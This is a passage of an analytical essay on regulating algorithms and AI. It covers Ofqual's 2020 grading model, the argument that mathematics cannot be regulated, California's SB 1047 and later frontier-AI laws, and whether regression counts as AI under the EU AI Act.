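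In a letter of 14 August, the Royal Statistical Society (2020) asked for an independent review of the models used across the UK. It said the confidentiality agreement would have stopped its fellows from commenting on the choice of model for years. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, replied that this was a misreading (Ofqual, 2020). He wrote that the agreement "does not preclude anyone from commenting on the model" and only protected confidential information shared within the group (quoted in Research Live, *Ofqual hits back at RSS A-level criticisms*). The society's chief executive called this defence "desperate".

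Even if Taylor was right about the wording, a member would have struggled to criticise in any detail a model known mainly from confidential meetings. The Royal Statistical Society had been raising doubts since Ofqual's first consultations, as its *RSS EPAG statement on grade adjustment in 2020 examinations in the UK* (2020) stressed a week before England's results.

### Withdrawal

Scotland had dropped its adjusted grades on 11 August, a week after publishing them. In England, students marched from Downing Street to the Department for Education. The campaign group Foxglove and an A-level student, Curtis Parfitt-Ford, threatened to take Ofqual to court, and another group, the Good Law Project, prepared a separate challenge. On 17 August, four days after results day, the government and Ofqual abandoned the model, so no court ruled on it. Each student would get the higher of the teacher's grade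 and the model's, as Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records.

On 26 August the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told pupils at a school in Leicestershire that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. The model had done roughly what Williamson asked. Ministers had decided to hold national grades steady, and the model kept them close to those of 2019. Officials had predicted the public challenge in March. Officials often use mathematics to make a choice look like nobody's, and Johnson got much the same benefit by blaming the algorithm, because his phrase suggests an accident.

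### Whether teachers' grades were fairer

Defenders of the model had correctly warned that teachers' grades would be inflated. At least 37.7% of A-level grades were A or above, about 90,000 more grades than the 2019 rate would have produced. Between 2018 and 2019 the share had changed by one percentage point. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Each prediction may have been reasonable, but some of those pupils would have had a bad day in a real exam.

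With teachers' grades restored, a pupil whose school had followed the guidance strictly also had a lower grade than an equally able pupil whose school had been optimistic, and no adjustment remained to correct this. Ofqual's *Annex Q* found that the model had cut teachers' grades by similar amounts across social groups overall. However, it had cut better-off students' grades by more at A and A*, and worse-off students' grades by more at lower grades. Restoring the teachers' grades therefore gave better-off students the bigger gain at the grades that selective universities ask for.

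This evidence supports adjusting teachers' grades, but it doesn't show that Ofqual's adjustment was the right one. Ministers could have let national results rise further. Ofqual could have had people review the 25,000 cases where the model and the teachers disagreed most, though that would have been a lot to do in the time available. The pupil ranked first in the biology class has a fair complaint against the model even if her teachers graded the rest of the class too generously.

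The higher grades also lasted beyond the summer. In *Letter from Dame Glenys Stacey to Rt Hon Gavin Williamson CBE MP*, Stacey (2020), Ofqual's acting head, wrote that for 2021 Ofqual would put public confidence above its better-known duty to secure standards. She expected the overall distribution of grades to be much like that of 2020. When the government cancelled exams again in January 2021, Williamson promised to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms".

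### A review by the statistics regulator

The day before England's results, the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, said that regulating how public bodies use models was not its role. It agreed to a review within days of the Royal Statistical Society's letter. It judged the work against the Code of Practice for Statistics, which was not written for grading algorithms. The model received this oversight because it was statistical, whereas insurers and score makers had used the same description to argue that they should be left alone. The regulator could recommend changes but not order them, and it did not rule on whether the model was lawful or on any student's grade.

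The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) covered all four UK nations. Their models differed, and all four lost public confidence. The review found that the teams had acted with integrity in a very hard task, but it criticised several decisions:

- The regulators put great confidence in a model's ability to give every student one correct grade while also holding national standards steady, and did not fully explain its limits.
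- They did not publish the full method before results day, partly to avoid alarming students or influencing teachers' grades.
- They drew on too narrow a range of technical critics, and few statisticians outside had endorsed the method.
- They checked results mostly in aggregate and left individual anomalies to the appeals process, although complaints about large drops were predictable.
- Where they tested public acceptance, they asked mainly about the process, not about what it would do to individuals.

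According to the review, a main cause of the anger was the belief that the models had disadvantaged poorer students, although the regulators' figures showed that attainment gaps had not widened. It concluded that public confidence depends on more than technical design, and that whoever commissions a model should ask whether its results would be acceptable even if they were "right". It also called for a clearly defined role for the commissioner, typically a minister, which would make it harder to blame a "mutant algorithm". Because people use "statistical model", "algorithm" and "AI" interchangeably, the review applied its findings to all of them, so on its view a public body gains nothing by pointing out that its method is ordinary statistics.

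The regulator has since published guidance that applies its principles of trustworthiness, quality and value to models generally. In February 2024, the government made its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard mandatory for central departments. They must publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public, and the standard covers statistical models as well as AI. Departments must state who is responsible for the tool, how it works, what data it uses, what part staff play in the decision and what risks they have considered. The standard does not require an outside body to approve the tool. If Ofqual had published such a record before results day in 2020, students could have learned that their school's past results might cap their grades.

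## The argument that mathematics cannot be regulated

Britain's transparency standard is based on the idea that a government can make rules about a formula. Some opponents of regulation have argued that it can't, because software is mathematics and legislatures have no right to control mathematics. This argument had its greatest legal success in the 1990s, in a dispute over encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it.

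### Code as speech

As a doctoral student in California, Daniel Bernstein designed an encryption method called Snuffle, partly to show that American export rules were absurd. The rules treated encryption software as a munition but did not cover one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a number from which nobody can feasibly recover the input. Bernstein built Snuffle around a hash function. In a simplified version, two people share a secret key. The sender feeds the key and a letter's position in the message into the hash function, gets 20, and adds it to C, the third letter, to make W, the 23rd. The recipient calculates the same 20 and subtracts it. Anyone could export the hash function, so the rules in effect required a licence only for the addition.

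Bernstein described Snuffle in a paper with equations, in a computer program and in a set of English instructions. The State Department said he needed a licence to export any of them, and exempted the paper only after he sued. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code, the program text that programmers write, is speech under the First Amendment. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (1996), a digital rights group that backed the suit, quoted her reasoning: "Like music and mathematical equations, computer language is just that, language".

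In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one, on free-speech grounds, against the licensing of encryption source code exports. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations, and that requiring a licence to publish equations would plainly raise a free-speech problem. But she also relied on defects in this licensing system. Officials could refuse any export they thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, there was no deadline once a case went to the president, and applicants could not appeal to a court. She called the ruling narrow and said that much software is surely not expressive. Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, thought most people want encryption code in order to encrypt things, not to read it.

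That September, the Ninth Circuit withdrew her opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) and ordered a rehearing before a larger panel. The government relaxed the export rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place.

Two years later, in *Universal v. Corley*, another appeals court, the Second Circuit, considered what a program does as well as what it expresses. Film studios had sued Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, for posting DeCSS, a program that unlocks copy-protected DVDs. The judges accepted that formulas and programs can be speech. But they reasoned that a program can do its work after a single click, while a recipe does nothing until a cook reads it and acts. They compared DeCSS to a skeleton key with a slogan on it, which the government may ban because it opens locks, even though the slogan is speech. They upheld the order that stopped Corley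 from posting the program.

The same court had earlier ruled on a program that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures. Its sellers urged customers to follow the signals mechanically, and the court let a regulator require the sellers to register, even though the program's output was words. A risk score that officials apply automatically looks similar. On this reasoning, the claim that AI is abstract mathematics protects someone who publishes an idea much better than someone who sells a program that applies it.

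### The laws of Australia

On 14 July 2017, Australia's prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, announced plans to make technology companies help police read encrypted messages. A journalist asked whether the laws of mathematics would trump the laws of Australia. Turnbull called the laws of mathematics "very commendable" but said that "the only law that applies in Australia is the law of Australia" (Turnbull, 2017, *Press Conference with the Attorney-General*).

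The remark drew much mockery, but Turnbull was right that Parliament can regulate any company that does business in Australia. The journalist also had a point, because with end-to-end encryption only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys. Parliament could fine a messaging company for failing to read a message, but the fine would not enable the company to read it. Parliament could also ban the service, or make the company keep copies of the keys, which a thief could then steal. Mathematics therefore limited what Turnbull could achieve by legislating. He wanted police access without a "backdoor", and when reporters asked how companies were supposed to provide it, he said that this was a matter for them.

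In *Encryption and Human Rights* (2017), a letter to Turnbull, Human Rights Watch urged him not to force companies to weaken their products. The Act that Parliament passed the following year partly addressed such concerns. According to the text on the Federal Register of Legislation (2018), agencies may order companies to help, but an order has no effect if it would make a company build a "systemic weakness" into its encryption, including a new ability to decrypt. The Act allows a weakness aimed at one person's device if it does not endanger anyone else's information.

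### From encryption to frontier AI

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz has invested billions of dollars in AI companies, made a similar argument about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In an essay quoted in AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023), he answered the fear that AI might decide to kill humanity by describing AI as "math – code – computers", which people build, own, use and control. In later posts he used the same idea to argue against regulation. Hays (2024), in *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen’s argument*, quotes one that called regulation of AI, or "math", "the foundation of a new totalitarianism".

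Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, replied at a conference in San Francisco on 20 November 2024. "Isn't your brain just math?" he asked, and added that by the same logic nobody should have feared Hitler. If a mathematical description made something harmless, everything would be harmless. This is a good answer to the claim that mathematics cannot be dangerous, but it does not show that AI models are dangerous. Amodei said that the models at the time were not smart or autonomous enough to pose much serious risk.

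Andreessen's description also counts against his legal conclusion. If people build, own and control AI, a legislature knows whom to hold responsible for it.

### What SB 1047 would have required

California's legislature tried to regulate large AI models with Senate Bill 1047, written by Senator Scott Wiener, which passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 in August 2024. According to an Assembly analysis, until 2027 the bill would mainly cover models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetical operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices.

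Engineers estimate the number of operations by multiplying six by the number of parameters in the model (the values that training adjusts) and the number of tokens in its training text (words or pieces of words). A model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the limit. With 20 trillion tokens, it takes about 1.2 × 10^26, just over the limit. Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. The larger training run then takes about 83 million chip-hours and costs about $167 million, so the bill applies. If the rental price falls to $1 an hour, the same run costs about $83 million and the bill no longer applies.

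Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol and be able to shut the model down completely, according to Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes AI safety bill*. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that developers would also have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if a model under their control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill would also have required yearly audits, protected whistleblowers and barred the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as help with weapons of mass destruction.

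In a letter published by the trade association CCIA (2024), a coalition of business groups objected that SB 1047 meant "regulating the technology itself". Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, went further in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024), calling models "neutral pieces of technology", no different from databases. He wanted the law to pursue people who misuse models and leave developers alone.

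The computer scientist Scott Aaronson defended the bill in a blog post, *In Support of SB 1047*. An anonymous commenter objected that language models are arrays of floating-point numbers that can only put text and images on a screen. Aaronson replied that programmers were already using models to write software, and that this software might soon run dams and power stations. He added that anyone who thinks serious harm is impossible has little reason to fear liability for it. That argument is persuasive about liability, but a developer would have had to pay for plans and audits even if no harm ever occurred.

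Critics made the more practical complaint that the bill held the original developer responsible for versions of a model that someone else had fine-tuned, or trained further, for less than $10 million. Midha compared this to blaming a carmaker for a crash in a car that the driver had modified, and other readers of Aaronson's post doubted that anyone could test for every possible change. Aaronson answered that fine-tuning can cheaply remove a model's safeguards. He argued that a company is reckless to publish a model if it knows that, without those safeguards, the model could help to start a pandemic. The two sides disagreed about who is best placed to prevent harm, and their disagreement would be the same if the product were a chemical.

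### Why the governor vetoed it

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it selected models by cost and computation, not by actual risk. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". It would also apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. His veto did not rest on the idea that AI is only mathematics. He rejected the view that there was "no problem here to solve" and wrote that California must adopt safety protocols, with enforceable consequences for bad actors.

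The first complaint implies that regulation should cover more models, but the second implies that it should cover fewer uses. Senator Wiener's office made much the same point in its response. Newsom's preferred tests were whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. These tests suit a hiring tool or a medical device better than a general-purpose model that someone might use to design a weapon.

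It is unclear from Newsom's veto message what persuaded him. He opens it by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Most of the venture capital industry had lobbied against the bill. Brice (2024), in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*, reported that Casado, another partner at Andreessen Horowitz, later admitted that he had been "driving the conversation" despite his obvious bias. The mathematics argument may have helped to rally opponents, but Newsom did not use it.

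### What the law regulates

Governments regulate bridges and casinos by making rules for the people who build and run them, even though equations can describe a bridge's loads and a casino's profits follow from elementary probability. SB 1047 would likewise have applied to companies that spent more than $100 million to make a product using neural network training methods. Anyone would still have been free to prove a theorem about neural networks or publish a better training method.

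The claim that AI is abstract mathematics is more convincing when a law restricts publication. Releasing a model's weights, the parameter values that training produces, means publishing a file of numbers. Researchers study these files, which is a reason to treat them as speech. A licensing system as arbitrary as the one Bernstein faced might well fail in court. But most people who download weights want to run the model, not read the numbers, and a court that followed *Corley* could allow restrictions aimed at what the model does. Platforms raise a related question when they argue that their rankings are speech.

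### Computing power as a measure of danger

None of this answers Newsom's complaint about computing power. Midha compared the number of operations used in training to the amount of steel in a car, which gives some indication of the car's size but little of what it can do. Training methods also become more efficient. If the computation needed for a given capability halves each year, one that takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations today will take 1.5 × 10^25 in three years, far below the limit.

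The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a think-tank commentary from August 2026, adds that developers can use a large model to train a much smaller one that inherits many of its abilities. Newer "reasoning" models also do much of their computation while answering questions, which a limit on training doesn't count. The Biden administration introduced the figure of 10^26 in a 2023 executive order, before any model had reached it. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI projects that more than 200 models will have done so by 2030. A fixed limit can therefore miss dangerous models while covering a growing number of unremarkable ones.

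It can also burden research. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, supported the bill's aim of making developers accountable. But he pointed out in Goldman (2024), *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, that public bodies, charities and groups of researchers also train models, and that these models help scientists and regulators understand the technology. The $100 million condition would have exempted nearly all of these models in 2024, though not necessarily one from a large public project.

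A crude compute threshold has the advantage that a regulator can apply it before training begins, whereas developers discover what a model can do only by testing it later. If the threshold only decides who must run those tests, it does not have to measure danger precisely. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer can rebut this presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the European Commission can change the figure. This seems better than a fixed line, although a small but dangerous model could still escape the presumption.

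### Modest descriptions of AI that support oversight

People who want more oversight have also described AI as mere statistics. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argued that a language model stitches together sequences of words according to how they occur in its training text, without reference to meaning. They thought this made models more hazardous, because readers naturally assume that fluent text comes from somebody who means it and can answer for it, and with a language model there is no such person.

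In "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", Bender and her colleagues describe a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after he posted "good morning" in Arabic and Facebook's translation software rendered it in Hebrew as "attack them". The translation was fluent, so the police could not tell from the text that it was wrong. The paper recommended that developers choose and document their training data carefully and consider who might be harmed before building a model. The case for documenting data does not depend on models being incapable, so it still holds even though the parrot image is now a poor guide to what AI can do. In 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard on the new problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, which a system that only recombined familiar text would be unlikely to do.

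Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, took a different deflationary view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compared AI to electricity and the internet, and expected it to change society greatly over decades while people remained in control. They argued that a model often lacks the context needed to identify a harmful request, because the same persuasive email may be marketing or fraud depending on who sends it. They therefore preferred defences where the harm would occur, such as email filters, and opposed limiting who can have powerful models.

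On that last point they are close to Midha, but they also supported transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, reporting of adverse events and protection for whistleblowers. Calling a product normal is a weak argument for exempting its makers from rules, since cars, medicines and boilers are normal products and are subject to safety laws.

### Laws after the veto

In September 2025 Newsom signed a less demanding successor, SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers but does not require a shutdown capability. The law still defines a frontier model by a threshold of 10^26 training operations, the kind of measure Newsom had criticised a year earlier. This suggests that he had objected more to how much the earlier bill required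 of developers than to how it selected models.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally had a cost condition and covered small models derived from large ones. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both with California's wording, and Illinois has since adopted a matching definition.

| Law or bill | Training operations | Further condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
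| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over 10^26 | Training cost over $100 million |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Strictest duties only for developers with revenue of $500 million or more |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10^26 | As in SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 | As in SB 53 |
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 | Developer can rebut the presumption of systemic risk |

In Congress, a bipartisan House draft called the Great American AI Act would use California's definition nationally. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI*, published in November 2026, describes two possible coalitions. Left-wing and right-wing populists might unite behind pauses in AI development and bans on new data centres. Moderates of both parties might combine some safeguards with faster adoption, the approach the think tank prefers. The two groups disagree about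 how fast AI should advance and who should benefit, but both assume that government can regulate it. The main legal conflict is now over whether states may do so, as in the federal government's challenge to Colorado's AI law.

AI could also revive the dispute in *Bernstein*. Suppose a company's unreleased model found a mathematical weakness in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The company might warn the government and keep the method to itself, or might want to publish the method as research.

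In the 1990s the government tried to stop a mathematician from publishing an encryption method, whereas here it would want to stop a company from publishing a way to break one. The danger would be clearer, but the government might still struggle in an American court. In the withdrawn opinion, Fletcher cited the Supreme Court's standard that national security justifies blocking publication only if it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Publishing a weakness that attackers would need years to exploit might not meet that standard. The weakness might also not stay secret for long, because another company's model could find it.

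## Whether regression counts as AI under EU law

The EU's AI Act applies only to systems that meet its definition of AI. A bank that scores loan applicants by formula must follow some of the Act's strictest rules, but only if the formula counts as AI. Many credit scores and insurance prices come from regression, so banks, insurers and actuaries have pressed the EU to confirm that regression is not AI. They rely mainly on the familiar-method claim, which could exempt their regression models from the Act if the EU accepts it.

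### From a list of techniques to "infers"

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed to define AI as software built with any method listed in an annex. The annex had three entries: machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based methods, and "statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods". Regression is a statistical approach, so a life insurer's regression-based pricing formula from the 1980s would have counted as AI.

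Critics objected that the list covered almost any software that calculates. In late 2022 member state governments dropped the statistical entry from their version, and in 2023 the European Parliament proposed a definition close to the OECD's. The final Act, in force since August 2024, has no list of techniques. Under Article 3(1), an AI system is machine-based, works with some degree of autonomy and may adapt after release. It also "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs such as predictions".

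Under Recital 12, part of the preamble that helps courts interpret the Act, inference goes beyond "basic data processing" by enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling". The recital excludes software that only carries out rules "defined solely by natural persons" from the definition of AI.

Suppose a manager at one lender decides to subtract 40 points from an applicant's score for a missed payment. Software that applies this rule is not AI, because a person made the rule. A second lender fits a logistic regression to records on 1,000 borrowers. Of the 900 who had never missed a payment, 30 defaulted, and of the 100 who had missed one, 20 defaulted. The odds of default are 7.25 times as high in the second group, so the regression gives a missed payment a weight of 1.98, the natural logarithm of 7.25. Nobody at the lender chose this weight, and the software worked out from the records how to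 turn a missed payment into a prediction, which seems to be what the definition describes.

Both sides can cite the drafting history. Legislators deleted "statistical approaches", which suggests that they wanted a narrower law. But they replaced the list of techniques with a test of what a system does, and regression can meet that test.

### What depends on the definition

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI, two of which matter most to banks and insurers. One is evaluating people's creditworthiness or setting their credit scores, unless the purpose is to detect fraud. The other is assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance.

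The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. For these two uses, the developer checks its own compliance before releasing the system. The lender or insurer that uses the system must assess its effect on fundamental rights, and a person it refuses can ask for an explanation.

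The Act exempts some systems on the high-risk list that do only minor or preparatory work. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, which credit scoring almost always does. A lender that wants to avoid the high-risk duties therefore has to argue that its formula isn't AI. Data Protection Report's *The Commission’s guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a commentary by lawyers, predicted that excluding regression "could be hugely impactful" for this reason.

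A regression outside the Act would still be subject to the SCHUFA ruling on automated decisions and the ban on sex-based insurance premiums that followed *Test-Achats*. Supervisors would still inspect banks and insurers. The industry could avoid the Act's additional requirements, above all the bias checks and fundamental rights assessments.

### The Commission's guidelines

The definition took effect on 2 February 2025, before the Commission had issued guidelines on how to interpret it. Three days later, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* that the guidelines were delayed because Commission departments disagreed about whether the Act should cover logistic regression, which lenders widely use for credit scoring. The Commission published the guidelines the next day. In *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition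 of AI system* (2025), Bertuzzi summarised them as excluding logistic regression, as the financial sector, especially banks, had asked.

Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, later wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that it and other financial groups had "successfully contributed to shifting the Commission's position toward a narrower interpretation". The paper also calls logistic regression a "rule-based" model, which is misleading because the weights come from data.

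The European Commission formally adopted its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* on 29 July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

The financial industry relies on paragraph 42, where the Commission excludes systems used to speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods" and gives linear and logistic regression as examples of such methods. The Commission reasons that these systems can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing.

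This wording is confusing because logistic regression is a kind of formula, not an optimisation method. Software uses an optimisation method to find the formula's weights. Read literally, paragraph 42 excludes software that speeds up that search, and has little bearing on a bank that uses the finished formula to refuse loans. The Commission's other examples, which include software that speeds up weather simulations and software that helps a satellite network share out bandwidth, fit the literal reading. But banks and insurers read the paragraph as excluding regression itself, and if the Commission had meant only to exclude faster ways of fitting regressions, it's hard to see why it would have named linear and logistic regression after a dispute about credit scoring.

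The Commission adds that a system may be basic data processing if people have used it "in consolidated manner for many years". This makes the claim that familiar methods are not AI part of the official test. But long use is a poor guide to what a method does. Banks have used neural networks to read handwritten cheques since the 1990s, and neural networks are still generally considered AI. If long use were enough to exempt a method, the Act would also cover fewer methods every year.

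In paragraph 49 the Commission excludes systems whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if they technically use machine learning. Its examples are mostly averages, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's mean. Suppose 5% of a lender's borrowers default. An average gives every applicant a risk of 5%, so it can't help the lender choose between them. A regression can, because it might give one applicant a risk of 1% and another 30%. It would be strange for "basic statistical learning rule" to include regression, because a neural network that predicted no better than a regression would then also fall outside the Act.

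Other paragraphs support counting regression as AI. The Commission writes in paragraph 23 that a system need not adapt after release to count as AI. According to paragraphs 29 to 31, "infers how" refers to the building phase, when the developer fits the model to data. In paragraphs 32 and 33, the Commission lists supervised learning, in which software learns from examples with known answers, as an AI technique. Its example is a spam filter that learns from emails labelled "spam" or "not spam". Developers can build such a filter with logistic regression, and they can build a credit score the same way from loan applications labelled "repaid" or "defaulted".

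In paragraph 46, the Commission also defines basic data processing as work without any "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage. Fitting a regression is modelling in any ordinary sense of the word, so it falls outside this definition.

Under the most natural reading of the Act, a regression that software has fitted to past borrowers and a lender uses to score new ones is an AI system. A lender could make a respectable argument for the opposite view from the Commission's guidelines, but the reasons they give are weak, and the Commission warns in paragraph 62 that no list can automatically determine whether a system counts as AI.

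### The objections of rights groups

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) reached a similar conclusion the day after the guidelines came out. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues that paragraph 42 covers regression only when someone uses it to improve mathematical optimisation. It cites paragraph 45, where the Commission distinguishes making a system run more efficiently from adjusting its "decision making models". When an agency uses logistic regression to decide who qualifies for welfare, the weights are the decision-making model. ICCL also called the test of long use "bizarre" and objected that the Commission had contradicted recital 12, which says that learning, reasoning or modelling alone is enough to go beyond basic data processing.

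A coalition of civil society groups, including European Digital Rights, had asked the Commission in January 2025 to state that the Act covers simple systems. The groups feared that developers would switch to simpler methods that did the same work with the same risks. They cited SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud, which a court in The Hague stopped in 2020. They argued that it had seemed simple and explainable but had seriously harmed poor people and ethnic minorities.

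These objections concern a system's effects on people, which depend on more than its method. They are less persuasive as a reason to apply every duty in full to every formula, since some duties exist because complex models are hard to understand.

### The campaign of 2026

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to make the AI Act simpler to apply. This gave the financial sector a chance to get its exemption written into law, which would be safer than a non-binding paragraph.

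In an opinion issued on 13 March, the European Central Bank (2026), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, asked legislators to exclude generalised linear models (GLMs) from the high-risk category when lenders use them for credit scoring. A GLM combines weighted inputs into a prediction, and linear and logistic regression are both examples.

EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, made a similar request in April. Its proposed amendment, quoted in Faccendini, Tenaglia and colleagues' *EIOPA – proposte di modifica all’AI Act* (2026), would have exempted life and health insurance systems "relying solely on" GLMs or generalised additive models (GAMs) "under human supervision". In a GAM, the effect of each input can follow a curve instead of a straight line. EIOPA argued that insurers had used GLMs since the 1980s and that the models were not autonomous, according to MLex's *Insurers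 seek to exclude their risk-assessment models from EU’s AI Act* (2026).

*The AAE supports EIOPA’s call to clarify the application* (2026), from the Actuarial Association of Europe, appeared a day after the letter. The association represents about 30,000 actuaries and describes its advice as "totally independent of industry interests".

German banks and insurers feared that the Commission was broadening its interpretation of AI. The German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026), a paper dated 23 April on behalf of about 2,500 companies, cites "indications" that the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees the Act, might extend its interpretation to common statistical methods. The companies said they had planned their investments around the February 2025 guidelines.

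The German Association of Actuaries published the fullest version of the argument in June, in *DAV Calls for Legal Clarification* (2026). Like the German banks, it wanted the Commission to confirm that these methods are not AI. The European Central Bank proposed only an exemption for one use. EIOPA was open to either solution, but its draft amendment also covered only the high-risk category.

The difference matters a great deal outside finance, because if a GLM is not an AI system, the Act does not apply to it, whoever uses it. An employer could use one to rank applicants, and a welfare agency could use one to choose whom to investigate, without any of the high-risk duties. The ban on predicting crime solely from profiling would not cover a GLM either. Actuaries can point to their training and supervisors as safeguards, but an employer or a police force using the same method may have neither.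 A broad exemption for the method would therefore rely on safeguards that exist mainly in banking and insurance.

### The German actuaries' formula

The campaigners first argue that GLMs are transparent. The European Central Bank described GLMs as "inherently interpretable", because anyone can trace the effect of their few weights. It concluded that they lack the "black-box" qualities that the high-risk rules were meant to address.

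The German Association of Actuaries illustrated this with a formula for the number of claims a driver makes in a year. The weights are invented, but motor insurers use formulas of this kind:

log(claims a year) = −3.50 − 0.025 × age + 0.000045 × km a year + 0.18 × regional class + 0.14 × type class

The logarithm is natural. German insurers use the regional class to rate a district's claims record and the type class to rate a car model's. For example, a 30-year-old driver who covers 12,000 km a year in a car of type class 3 might move from a district in regional class 2 to one in class 5.

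| Part of the formula | In regional class 2 | In regional class 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting value | −3.50 | −3.50 |
| Age 30 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| 12,000 km a year | +0.54 | +0.54 |
| Regional class | +0.36 | +0.90 |
| Type class 3 | +0.42 | +0.42 |
| Total | −2.93 | −2.39 |
| Claims a year | 0.053 | 0.092 |

The last row is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the total. If the average claim costs €3,000, the driver's expected annual claims cost rises from about €160 to €275.

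The reason is fully visible in the model, where each step up in regional class multiplies the estimate by about 1.2. Moving house raises this driver's estimate exactly as much as doubling her mileage to 24,000 km would have. A neural network might give the same two estimates, but nobody could read the effect of the district from its weights.

The formula doesn't establish whether the district is an acceptable reason to charge her more. Suppose 80% of group A live in class 2 districts and 20% in class 5, compared with 40% and 60% of group B. If the drivers are otherwise identical, the average estimate is about 0.061 claims a year for group A and 0.076 for group B, which is 25% higher, although the formula doesn't include group membership. Heavier traffic in class 5 districts might justify the whole difference. The district might also be a proxy for ethnicity or income, if members of group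 B live there because landlords elsewhere turn them away.

Transparency does help with this question, because an auditor who knows where the two groups live can calculate the 25% in a few minutes. But someone has to be responsible for doing it, and the AI Act's bias checks would give that job to the developers of high-risk systems. The checks would not apply to the actuaries' example in any case, because car insurance is not on the high-risk list. They would apply to a health insurer's formula with a regional class if the formula counted as AI.

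When a formula is visible, people can also see where it may be wrong. This one lowers the estimate by about 2.5% for every year of age, so an 80-year-old driver gets less than half the estimate of a 50-year-old. If the oldest drivers have more accidents, an insurer using the formula would undercharge them, and would need a GAM to let the curve turn upwards. The actuaries contrast the GLM's smooth predictions with a neural network's irregular ones. But the GLM's predictions are smooth because experts chose a smooth formula, and the risk itself may be less regular.

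### Human control

The German actuaries stress that experts choose what to predict, which inputs to use and how the inputs interact, and that experts approve every update. They do not claim that their models are value-free. British actuaries similarly told Parliament in 1853 that their work required judgement. The German actuaries want the Commission to trust both their profession and the method it has used for three decades. Their position is more candid than Hoffman's and fits the facts better than a claim that the data determine everything.

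People specify the form of a generalized linear model (GLM), but software estimates its weights from data. This weakens the actuaries' legal argument that GLMs lack autonomy because people specify the whole equation in advance. The Commission also sets a low bar for autonomy. A system meets it if it can produce an output by itself from inputs that a person typed in, as an automated pricing formula does.

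The actuaries argue, second, that a GLM does not change while in use. This is also true of many neural networks, because their developers fix the weights before release. If a fixed model could not be AI, much of what people call AI would be exempt. The Commission has also said that adaptiveness is optional.

Besides regression, their list of classical methods includes clustering, which sorts cases into groups without labelled examples, and principal component analysis, which compresses many inputs into a few. The Commission's guidelines name clustering and dimensionality reduction, the family that includes principal component analysis, as unsupervised machine learning techniques. Actuaries have used both methods for a long time, which suggests that some machine learning is old rather than that these methods fall outside it.

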